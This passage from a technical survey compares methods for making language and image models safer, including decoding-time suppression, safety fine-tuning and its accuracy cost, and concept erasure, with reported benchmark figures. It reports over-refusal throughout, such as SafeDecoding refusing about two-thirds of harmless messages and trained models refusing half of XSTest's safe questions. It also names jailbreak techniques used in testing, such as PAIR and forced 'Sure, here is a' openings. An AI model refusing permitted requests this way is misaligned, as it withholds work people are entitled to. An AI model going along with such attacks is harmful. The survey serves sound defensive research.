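The insult nearly vanishes at *α* = 1. But the anti-expert's training text happened to mention teachers less often than plumbers, so the formula also favors "teacher", multiplying the odds of "plumber" against "teacher" by 0.6 for each unit of *α*. Raising *α* from 1 to 3 does almost nothing except strengthen this accidental preference. At *α* = 3, the KL divergence from the base model is 0.45 nats, about twice the 0.22 needed to remove the insult completely.

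Rare tokens are a bigger danger. Suppose the base model gives a nonsensical token a probability of 0.01%, and the expert gives it 20 times the probability that the anti-expert does. Setting *α* = 3 then multiplies the token's weight by 20³, or 8,000. Liu and colleagues therefore discard the base model's unlikely tokens before reweighting the rest. They also train the expert and anti-expert on comments from the same source, so that the subtraction cancels what they have in common, such as an informal style.

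On GPT-2 Large, with *α* = 2, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 13%, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. With the base model itself as the expert, the cancellation was poorer. That chance fell only to 19%, and perplexity rose to 52.

A developer can also create the expert and anti-expert by giving one model two different prompts, as Diaconescu and colleagues did. This closed 29% of their toxicity gap, less than the plain instruction did, but it retained more knowledge than the other six methods. In a validation run, however, every dial setting from 0.25 to 1 widened the gap, and the final setting of 2.2 narrowed it by only 2%.

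*SafeDecoding* (2024) applies a similar idea to refusals, using a copy of the model with extra safety training as the expert. In *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi tested it on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. SafeDecoding answered 7% of the harmful messages, compared with 32% for ordinary decoding, but it refused about two-thirds of the harmless ones, while ordinary decoding refused well under a fifth.

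### Acting only on signs of risk

One way to protect harmless requests is to use a gate, a test that determines when to apply suppression. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses a small safety-trained expert model only at steps where its predictions continue to differ greatly from the base model's. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) also uses a small expert model, and switches between a useful and a cautious mode based on how often the two models' predictions match.

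SafeNudge, which Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) present in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, leaves the token probabilities unchanged until it detects a potentially unsafe answer. After each new token, a small classifier uses the model's internal state to score the answer so far. If the score exceeds a threshold *τ*, the program inserts a sentence, hidden from the user, that begins "Sorry, I was going to generate an unsafe response". It then repeats the last few words of the answer and lets the model continue.

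Fonseca and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with 260 harmful requests, forcing each answer to open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a". They compared it with c-FUDGE, a reweighting method that uses the same classifier to block individual tokens:

| Measure | No safeguard | c-FUDGE | SafeNudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 55.4% | 45.4% | 25.0% |
| Perplexity, harmful requests | 5.4 | 20.2 | 6.6 |
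| Perplexity, ordinary tasks | 10.5 | 11.1 | 14.5 |
| Score on ordinary tasks | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Time per token, harmful requests | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

SafeNudge performs much better in the cases it is meant to handle, probably because the model moves away from the harmful response in its own words instead of having to finish a sentence without the natural next word. But the gate doesn't fully protect ordinary tasks, where perplexity rose by 38% and the score fell by a tenth. The method also needs a model that already tends to behave safely. On a version of Llama with its safety training removed, it reduced the unsafe rate only from 82.7% to 72.3%.

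The threshold *τ* can lie anywhere in a fairly wide range. SafeNudge's classifier rejected few ordinary answers at values above 0.2 and still caught most harmful ones at values up to 0.8.

Gradient-Controlled Decoding tests whether a prompt is harmful before the model starts its answer. Chiniya and colleagues compute how the model's weights would have to change to make "Sure" a more likely reply, and do the same for "Sorry". If both sets of changes resemble those for known harmful prompts, the method starts the answer with "Sorry, I can't" and the model continues from there. This guarantees the opening words under any sampling settings, but a false alarm also pushes a harmless request towards refusal. The test adds 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first token.

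Chiniya and colleagues report 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe, an earlier detector that uses only "Sure". That holds on XSTest, where the published precision and recall imply that false positives fell from about 32 to 15 of the 250 safe questions. But the share of harmful questions missed rose from 5% to 9%. On ToxicChat, false positives rose from about 79 to 129 of 4,717 harmless messages, while the share of harmful messages missed fell from 34% to 27%. A different threshold on GradSafe might also have lowered one type of error while raising the other.

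### Optimising the prompt's embeddings

A language model converts each token of the prompt into a vector called an embedding before processing it. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjust these vectors for each prompt until the answer is safe. The model first answers normally, and OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer in 13 categories of harm. If the highest score *Φ* is below 0.1, the answer stands. Otherwise the program adds random noise *U* to the embeddings *X* eight times, generates and scores an answer each time, and estimates which direction raises the score:

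$$g = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

Here *μ* sets the size of the noise. The program moves the embeddings a fixed distance against *g* and tries again, up to ten times. The changes are small enough that every vector remains closest to its original token, so the prompt still reads the same.

On 2,000 adversarial prompts, the number of flagged answers fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 165 to 0 for Qwen3 14B. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the five models, was the only one that still produced flagged answers, and its count fell from 278 to 59.

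Each optimisation step requires nine generated answers and nine calls to the moderation service. With two workstation GPUs and answers of 128 tokens, optimisation averaged 12 seconds per prompt for Llama and 28 for Qwen3. Saglam and Kalogerias say that only 218 of the 2,000 prompts triggered optimisation on Llama, usually for one step. With one step and the final check, each of those prompts takes ten answers. The rest take one each, so the average is about two answers per prompt.

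The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the same service steers the method and grades the final answers. Incoherent text would also score low, and the experiments did not measure the quality of the altered answers. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found less toxicity at comparable perplexity, but for models that only continue a text. It is also unclear whether redrawing the answer ten times at a higher temperature, which needs no access to the embeddings, would work as well.

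### Where to measure perplexity

*The Tokens Strike Back* shows how much a quality check can miss when it uses the wrong prompts. Its method, SADDER, is for text diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks or random tokens and fill in or revise many positions at once. SADDER builds on the Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD), the text version of the safe denoisers for images. SAD shifts token probabilities away from a set of unsafe examples. SADDER adds a gate at each position that applies this shift only if the model's internal state there is closer to the average for harmful answers than to the average for safe ones.

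The main experiment had LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, continue 600 prompts likely to produce unsafe text. It compared SADDER with CSD, which pushes internal states away from a harmful direction, as a steering vector does, and then regenerates suspicious words:

| Method | Unsafe rate | Perplexity, harmful prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 38.6% | 21.1 | 17.5 | 32 |
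| SAD | 32.4% | 29.3 | 30.0 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 42.1 | 18.4 | 32 |
| CSD | 22.4% | 225 | 21.6 | 62 |
| Best of 8 | 19.0% | 20.5 | 19.5 | 256 |

CSD looks clearly better than SADDER on unsafe rate and on perplexity for harmless prompts, but its perplexity on harmful prompts is 225, so much of the text there is probably broken. SADDER shows a far milder version of the same pattern. Compared with SAD, its gate removes nearly all the damage on harmless prompts but increases it on harmful ones.

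Choosing the best of eight complete answers, at eight times the compute, gave the lowest unsafe rate without raising perplexity on harmful prompts. So for this model, the rise in perplexity under the other methods comes from the methods themselves, not from the fact that a polite continuation of a hostile prompt is more surprising than a hostile one. On another diffusion model, UDLM, redrawing answers did not reduce the unsafe rate at any budget tested.

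SADDER's advantage also depends on the model. On Dream, a similar model, plain SAD reached lower unsafe rates than SADDER. In a test with adversarial prompts on the instruction-trained version of Dream, a rival method, DiffuGuard, cut the attack success rate from 82% to 33% according to one judge, but the unsafe rate rose from 81% to 84% according to another. The answers had a perplexity of 537, so the judges may just have disagreed about how to classify incoherent text.

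On the same model, a variant of SADDER that applies SAD everywhere for the first few steps reduced refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 55.5% to 17.9%. Harmful answers to the unsafe counterparts rose from 0% to 6.9%, so part of the drop in refusals came from weaker suppression.

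## Safety fine-tuning of language models

Safety fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, which filters, instructions and token reweighting leave unchanged. The fine-tuned model then behaves more safely without an extra program at run time. In supervised fine-tuning, developers raise the probability of example answers, usually refusals of harmful requests. They can also use PPO, GRPO or DPO, all of which fell well short of the theoretical limit in the earlier Apple comparison.

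### Settings that training fixes

Most recipes minimise some version of

$$L_{\text{general}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{harm}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where *q* is the model in training and *p* the base model. The first term measures errors on ordinary tasks and the second penalises harmful answers. Developers can change the weight *α* on the harm penalty, the strength *λ* of the KL penalty that ties the model to its base, the share of safety examples in the data, and the number of training steps.

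These knobs can easily improve safety while reducing quality, or the reverse. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 10,000 safety examples. Its score for resisting harmful requests on the StrongReject test rose from 57 to 98, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, fell from 67 to 41. Adding 10,000 general examples restored the IFEval score to 65 but lowered the StrongReject score back to 57. A KL penalty is similarly blunt because it discourages every departure from the base model, including those that make the model safer.

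None of these settings can be changed after training. Each value needs its own training run and its own tests, so a trade-off curve with ten points requires ten models. This takes little compute for small experiments. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples in about ten minutes on eight processors. But *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 processors to train the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. An operator also can't give a nurse and a schoolchild different settings without running two models.

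### The safety tax

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers can make one by training an ordinary chat model on worked solutions, which improves its accuracy but weakens its earlier safety training. In March 2025, Huang and colleagues measured what a reasoning model loses when that safety is restored. Their main test used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a Qwen chat model.

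They trained it on either of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions, going through the set five times. In DirectRefusal, each question comes with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. In SafeChain, the model sees a long chain of thought before the safe answer. They then asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers. The accuracy tests were AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems):

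| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain lowered it by 7 points, although the SafeChain paper had reported better reasoning on some tests. The 7-point loss is less certain because AIME24 has only 30 problems, and the drop on that test amounts to three of them.

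Two other reasoning models built from the same chat model lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal. SafeChain's effect varied more. After SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point, and its share of harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points and was no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The gap between the two datasets is partly due to unequal suppression strength, since DirectRefusal removed nearly all harmful answers and SafeChain only half. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a more equal comparison in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained the smaller s1.1-7B on each of three datasets, and the resulting models gave safe answers 98% to 99% of the time on three safety tests. Average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with DirectRefusal, but only to 40.7% with STAR-1,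 whose refusals reason from written policies. It fell to 21.1% with R1-ACT, whose examples contain a short structured check for harm, so reasoned refusals can preserve much more accuracy than direct ones but don't always do so.

Huang and colleagues conjecture that training examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing, which would explain why DeepSeek's model lost so little accuracy from training on SafeChain, a dataset written by a larger DeepSeek model. Xie and colleagues found that their trained models kept reusing stock sentences such as "I should not answer this question", which they think explains why the models' answers to mathematics problems had so few words in common with the base model's. If so, some of the lost accuracy comes from a habit that the models learned from short refusals and carried over to other questions, and the underlying ability may still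 be there.

### Training on the model's own words

Xie and colleagues used the conjecture to design a fix called distribution-grounded refinement (DGR). Before training, the model rewrites each example thought and refusal in its own words. A program discards rewrites that exceed 5,000 tokens or comment on the rewriting task, and uses the original text instead.

With DirectRefusal, rewriting the examples raised the 7B model's accuracy after training from 18.5% to 48.7%. In a separate test with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. This is good evidence that the wording of the examples matters. But the rewritten examples also suppressed harm less, which may explain part of the recovery in accuracy. On adversarial requests from the WildJailbreak collection, safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2%, and for a 32B model from 91.6% to 82.0%.

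Xie and colleagues got their best result by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The model gave safe answers 98.7% of the time, and its accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the base model's. It is unclear how much the rewriting contributed, because the control run, which used the original wording, probably barely trained the model. Its results matched the base model's to the decimal on five of eight tests.

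Rewritten examples are still fixed texts, and the model may never produce those exact texts itself. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, train on answers that the model writes during training. Their method, OPSA, uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher reads the same request with an extra instruction *c*, which encourages refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it is not. At every token of the model's own answer *y*, training then reduces

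$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

In practice, Fu and colleagues average this divergence with the divergence in the other direction. Where the model and teacher already agree, there is little to correct. On harmful requests, the two disagree most within the first ten tokens, where an answer begins with something like "Sure" or a refusal, so training concentrates there. Fu and colleagues chose the instruction by trying 30 candidates and keeping the one that turned the most unsafe answers into safe ones.

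They compared OPSA with SafeChain and with ThinkSafe, which trains on fixed answers that the model wrote beforehand. Averaging their results over five models gives:

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

The loss of 0.4 points is the net result of two opposite changes. Accuracy in mathematics and science fell for all five models, by 2.1 points on average, while accuracy in programming rose by about as much. The programming scores come from a single attempt per problem and the others from eight, so the loss in mathematics and science is better established than the gain in programming. On safety, three of the five models did worse with OPSA than with ThinkSafe against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its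 prompt in response to the model's answers.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) also trains on the model's own answers, but it counts the divergence only for 50 tokens typical of refusals and needs just 100 harmful requests. Successful attacks on Qwen3-4B fell from 2.9% to 0.9%, and its average general score went from 71.7 to 71.4. On Llama 3 8B, successful attacks fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. The method's teacher also refuses harmless requests, but none of the 12 benchmarks in the main comparison measures over-refusal.

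### Removing the conflict between gradients

Other repairs change the training step itself. The gradient of a loss shows how it would change if each weight moved slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If a safety step overlaps with the gradient for, say, mathematics, it can make the model worse at mathematics. Sun, Zhang and colleagues' method, OGPSA, computes gradients on small sets of general examples, turns them into perpendicular unit vectors *uⱼ*, and subtracts the overlap from the safety gradient *g*:

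$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_j \langle g, u_j \rangle\, u_j$$

To a first approximation, the remaining step leaves the losses on those examples unchanged. The protection weakens as the weights change, so the method recomputes the vectors every few steps.

On Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO lowered the IFEval score from 64.3 to 51.9. With OGPSA, the score was 64.0 and the model resisted harmful requests slightly better. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 73.5% to 72.1% without OGPSA and to 70.6% with it. The method protects what its reference examples cover, here helpfulness and truthfulness.

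OGPSA's headline gain, from 34.0% to 42.7%, overstates its benefit. The figure is an average of percentage changes over ten tests, and about 7.5 points of the gain come from one test of factual recall, SimpleQA, where the score rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. The base model scored only 3.3% on that test, so this small recovery counts as a large relative change.

SAVeR² combines projection with rewards for both safety and correctness. On harmful requests, GPT-4o scores whether the model's reasoning recognises the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether they agree with each other, and whether the answer is useful. On ordinary problems, a program checks the mathematical result or runs the code. If *g_s* and *g_r* are the gradients for safety and reasoning, the method uses

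$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

It therefore removes the overlap only when the two conflict. If *g_r* = (1, 0) and *g_s* = (−1, 2), the safety step becomes (0, 2). If *g_s* = (1, 2), the safety step also helps reasoning and stays unchanged, whereas OGPSA would still reduce it to (0, 2).

In tests on three DeepSeek models, average safety scores rose from 31 to 83 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 44 to 93 for the one with 7 billion, and from 66 to 94 for the one with 14 billion. Average ability went from 45.9 to 47.4, from 65.5 to 64.8, and from 73.4 to 73.8, respectively.

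### Whether the tax disappears

The repairs used different models and tests, so only the figures within each row are comparable:

| Repair and test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With repair | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGR, 7B model, four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| DGR, 32B model, four reasoning tests | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 61% |
| OPSA, five models, five tests | 68.3 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 90% |
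| OGPSA, 7B model, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 97% |
| SAVeR², 7B model, five tests | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 82% |

("Ordinary" means SafeChain in the OPSA row and GRPO with a single safety reward in the SAVeR² row.)

The safety tax clearly shrinks, in some cases to a level these tests can't detect. This fits the earlier calculation, in which ideal suppression leaves harmless answers alone, but the results don't show that the tax is gone. *SAVeR²* describes its projection as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", but its proof covers only the first-order effect of each step on the reasoning problems used in training. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, still fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without projection, it fell to 32.5%, which probably means two fewer problems solved.

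The base model is also too easy a comparison for SAVeR², because the method trains on mathematics and code as well as safety. Training on mathematics and code could hide a loss in quality caused by the safety training. A fairer comparison would train the base model on the same mathematics and code, without the safety training.

DeepSeek claimed early on that safety training was compatible with strong reasoning. Its 2025 report on R1, quoted by Huang and colleagues, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and harmless "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". In the SAVeR² tests, the 671B R1 gave safe final answers to 94.6% of risky requests, but its written reasoning met the safety standard only 38.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.4% and 40.5%, and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.0% and 48.9%. After SAVeR² training, R1 scored 98.8%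 and 73.0%, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The gain in safe reasoning is large partly because SAVeR² trains for it directly.

### How training teaches over-refusal

A model can keep its mathematical ability and still refuse too much. If every safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, the safety data include no examples of answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Xie and colleagues' base model answered all the safe questions in XSTest, the over-refusal test described earlier. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it answered about half.

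After training on R1-ACT, the model still answered 81% of harmless requests, because the full dataset also teaches it to conclude that a request is harmless. When Xie and colleagues trained on just ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful, the model answered only 44%. Ten examples were still enough for most of the safety gain. Ten DirectRefusal examples cut harmful answers from 55% to 6%, and 1,000 cut them to 1%. The model could apparently already refuse, but needed much more help learning when to do so.

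SAVeR² reduces over-refusal by including harmless requests that look suspicious in safety training. The model is rewarded for reasoning that such a request is innocent and then answering it well. On three over-refusal tests, the average refusal rate was 5% before safety training, 48% after training without these requests and 22% after training with them. Including them lowered safety from 99% to 96%. They prevented more than half of the increase in refusals, but the model still refused over four times as many harmless requests as it did before safety training.

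Another way to reduce over-refusal is to allow responses between full compliance and refusal. SAVeR²'s reward for usefulness also applies to harmful requests, where it favours a clear refusal followed by safe, constructive advice. In 2025, OpenAI used a related approach for GPT-5 called "safe completions", which rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety rules allow. Someone who asks about a dangerous chemical reaction might then get the general chemistry and a safety warning, but not the recipe. This makes wrong guesses about the user's intentions matter less, but partial answers are harder to grade than refusals.

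### Sampling rare bad outputs on purpose

Ordinary reinforcement learning becomes less effective as bad answers become rarer, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces one during training. If one answer in a million is bad, bad answers will almost never appear in training, but a service with billions of requests will produce thousands of them.

In October 2025, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, introduced a method called RePULSe that looks for these answers deliberately. It trains a second language model to imitate the distribution

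$$\sigma(y) \propto q(y)\, e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

where *q* is the main model, *r* the reward and *β* a positive constant. This favours answers that have a low reward but that the main model might still give. Each training step draws answers from both models. The main model's answers go into ordinary reinforcement learning, while the method directly lowers the main model's probability of the bad answers from the second model. The weight *α* on this extra penalty is the safety knob, and *α* = 0 gives ordinary training.

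In a small test, Zhao and colleagues had DistilGPT2 continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of a listed swear word. With ordinary reinforcement learning, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. With RePULSe, it kept falling to a much lower level. The two methods had nearly the same average reward.

That test had no KL penalty. With one, the optimal model *q_λ* from the earlier calculation still gives bad outputs some probability, so making them any rarer must lower the average score minus the penalty. The unavoidable loss is tiny when bad outputs are rare. If *q_λ* produces them 0.1% of the time, removing them all lowers this score by at least *λ* times the minimum change of −ln(0.999) nats, or 0.002 reward points at *λ* = 2, and any larger loss comes from the training method.

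Zhao and colleagues also tested RePULSe with KL penalties on two small chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Where very low-reward answers were rarest, RePULSe had a better trade-off than ordinary training between the average score and the share of such answers, even with half as many updates to the main model to offset the computation used by the second one. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to settle, ordinary training with twice as many updates did better. It is unclear whether the method works for large models that already misbehave very rarely, since the second model would have few bad answers to learn from. If it does work, the second model is a hazard, because its purpose is to produce harmful text.

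### Switches that still work after training

Some methods train a knob into the model so that an operator can adjust it later. Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, added a "safety bit" halfway through the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They first trained a classifier to set the bit to 1 for safe prompts and 0 for unsafe ones. Then they trained the later layers on 9,000 ordinary prompts, each paired with a helpful answer when the bit was 1 and a refusal when it was 0. The bit was the only difference between the two cases, so the model learned to obey it. The XSTest results are:

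| Setting | Safe questions answered | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit fixed at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit fixed at 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the classifier | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The switch works almost perfectly, but the classifier that operates it is less reliable. The classifier separated safe from unsafe prompts in data like its training set, yet it blocked two-thirds of XSTest's safe questions, including one about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Across 12 combinations of question set and attack, the average attack success rate fell from 24% to about 2%, though about 20% of attacks still succeeded on one question set with an added suffix.

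The extra module also makes the model less accurate, even when the model is free to answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 36.1% to 24.0%. Fine-tuning on the same helpful answers without the module lowered it only to 33.6%, so most of the loss comes from the module and the training that goes with it. MMLU accuracy fell from 46.2% to 41.7%. Feng and colleagues partly blame the narrow training data, which contained no mathematics.

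*DIAL* (2026) offers a continuous setting, which controls how strongly a model follows a written instruction. It starts from the same kind of reweighting as the previous section:

$$q_\alpha(y) \propto p(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\; p(y \mid x, c)^{\alpha}$$

Here *c* is the instruction. At *α* = 0 the instruction has no effect, at *α* = 1 the model follows it as in an ordinary prompt, and at higher values the model exaggerates it. Computing this directly takes two runs of the model per token. DIAL instead trains a small adapter that adjusts the model's internal signals to approximate the result in one run, for values of *α* from 0.5 to 2. On Gemma 2 9B, the adapter kept 96% to 99% of the original speed in one standard serving program. As *α* increased from 0.5 to 2, judges' scores for how strongly the answers expressed a requested concept rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42 out of 2.

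The adapter is less reliable for exact requirements. On IFEval, Gemma passed 72.8% of the tests with an ordinary prompt but only 53.8% with the adapter alone at *α* = 2. Using both raised this to 77.4%, but turning the adapter up did not help every model. With both, Llama 3.1 8B passed 78.0% at *α* = 0.5 but 71.2% at *α* = 2, below its 73.6% with the prompt alone. High settings can also make answers less coherent. *DIAL* suggests parental controls as one use, but its main experiments cover concepts, personas and formatting, not harmful requests. Unlike Safe Transformer, *DIAL* leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

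## Erasing concepts from the weights of image models

Concept erasure edits the weights of an image model so that it no longer produces a named concept, such as nudity, a cartoon character or a painter's style. It matters most for models that anyone can download, because people who run a model themselves can delete a filter or switch off guidance such as Safe Latent Diffusion, while an edit to the weights stays in place. But the model uses the same weights to generate everything else, so erasing one concept can damage other images. Most of the research since 2023 has tried to limit this damage.

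### Fine-tuning away from a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which needs only the concept's name and no example pictures. At each training step, the model partly denoises a picture *zₜ* for the prompt *c*, which names the concept. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise twice, once with *c* and once with an empty prompt. Training minimises

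$$\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \Big(\epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]\Big) \right\rVert^2$$

where *ε_θ* is the model in training and *ε* the frozen copy. The erase scale *η* is the safety knob. At *η* = 0, the model would learn to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. At the usual *η* = 1, it learns to move away from the concept. If the frozen copy predicts 5 for some number in the latent without a prompt and 7 with the concept's name, the target is 3.

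This target has the same form as a constant negative prompt, so ESD in effect trains the negative prompt into the weights. Changing *η* requires another training run, which is 1,000 steps with one image each in the original recipe. The loss also has no term for other prompts, and *CRCE* (2025) lists this neglect of related and unrelated concepts as a key limitation.

The choice of which layers to tune is a second knob. Cross-attention layers let the prompt influence the picture, while the other layers produce similar features whether or not the prompt mentions them. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by tuning only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x), other artists' styles changed little. Tuning the other layers instead (ESD-u) also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other styles. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, which often appears even when the prompt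 doesn't mention it.

### Solving for new weights directly

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), or UCE, replaces training with a formula. In a cross-attention layer, two matrices turn each word's embedding into a "key", which affects where in the picture the word acts, and a "value", which affects what it adds there. Call either matrix *W*, and its original version *W*₀. UCE chooses the *W* that minimises

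$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2$$

The first sum makes each concept *cᵢ* on the erase list *E* act like a replacement *cᵢ**, so that "Van Gogh" might act like "art". The second keeps the concepts on a protected list *P* as they were. The last term discourages change in general, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that it also guarantees that the solution exists:

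$$W = W_0\Big(\sum_{E} c_i^{*} c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

An operator can adjust the protection weight *λ*, the protected list and which layers to edit. Each new setting takes seconds to compute, so tracing a trade-off curve takes far less work than with ESD, although someone still has to generate and judge the pictures.

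### Why erasing "red car" damages "red bus"

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, show a model that can no longer draw a red bus properly after the erasure of "red car". UCE's formula explains how this happens. Suppose that *c* stands for "red car", *d* for "red bus", and the protected list is empty. The edit then changes the layer's output for "red bus" by

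$$W d - W_0 d = \frac{c \cdot d}{\lambda + \lVert c \rVert^2}\,(W_0 c^{*} - W_0 c)$$

The bracket is the full shift from "red car" to its replacement. "Red bus" receives a share of that shift in proportion to its overlap with "red car", *c* · *d*. For vectors of length one and an invented overlap of 0.8, the shares are:

| Setting | Shift of "red car" | Shift of "red bus" |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0.1, no protected list | 91% | 73% |
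| *λ* = 1, no protected list | 50% | 40% |
| *λ* = 0.1, "red bus" protected | 81% | 14% |
| *λ* = 1, "red bus" protected | 40% | 24% |

Without a protected list, raising *λ* weakens the erasure and the damage by the same factor, so the bus always moves 80% as far as the car. Adding "red bus" to the list makes the erasure far more selective. But separating two similar phrases takes a larger edit (28% larger at *λ* = 0.1), which can disturb phrases on neither list. A high *λ* also limits this larger edit, so the protected bus moves further at *λ* = 1 than at 0.1.

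The overlap comes partly from the shared word "red" and partly from shared features, since cars and buses both have wheels and windows and appear on roads. The overlap causes damage because the layer uses the same *W* for every word of every prompt. A real model has many such layers and several embeddings per phrase, so the shares won't be this simple. But the rule probably holds roughly for fine-tuning too, since fine-tuning changes the same shared weights. The rule also helps explain why erasing a broad concept often leaves many of its specific forms intact, as Saha and colleagues found.

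Erasing a concept can do more harm to concepts that share its features than to others in its category. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) reports results for erasing Snoopy with MACE, a method that trains a small adapter for each concept and merges the adapters into the weights. The FID between the edited model's pictures and the original's was 118 for Mickey Mouse and 112 for SpongeBob, but only 43 for ordinary dogs, even though Snoopy is a dog.

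Upman and colleagues' own method works while the model runs, and removes mainly the part of Snoopy's internal direction that a set of retained concepts does not share. It changed Mickey by 4.4, compared with 5.7 for a similar method that removes the whole direction, and it erased Snoopy slightly better. MACE changed Mickey far more than either method, so most of the gap between MACE and their method must come from something other than the choice of direction.

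### The Side Effect Evaluation

Saha and colleagues built a benchmark, the Side Effect Evaluation, to measure such damage. For each of 79 kinds of object from COCO, they wrote 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", by optionally adding one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. They generated four images for each of the 5,056 prompts, or 20,224 per model.

They tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each at its default settings. Besides ESD, UCE and MACE, these were RECE, which repeats a UCE-style edit on embeddings that still bring the concept back; SPM, which trains a small adapter; and AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the text encoder against adversarial prompts. CLIP and three vision-language models checked whether each picture showed the concept in its prompt. Averaged over these four judges, the results are:

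| Method | Erased concepts still drawn | Other concepts drawn correctly | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 36% |
| UCE | 30% | 67% | 53% |
| RECE | 23% | 59% | 58% |
| MACE | 27% | 57% | 59% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25% | 56% | 61% |
| ESD | 33% | 54% | 61% |
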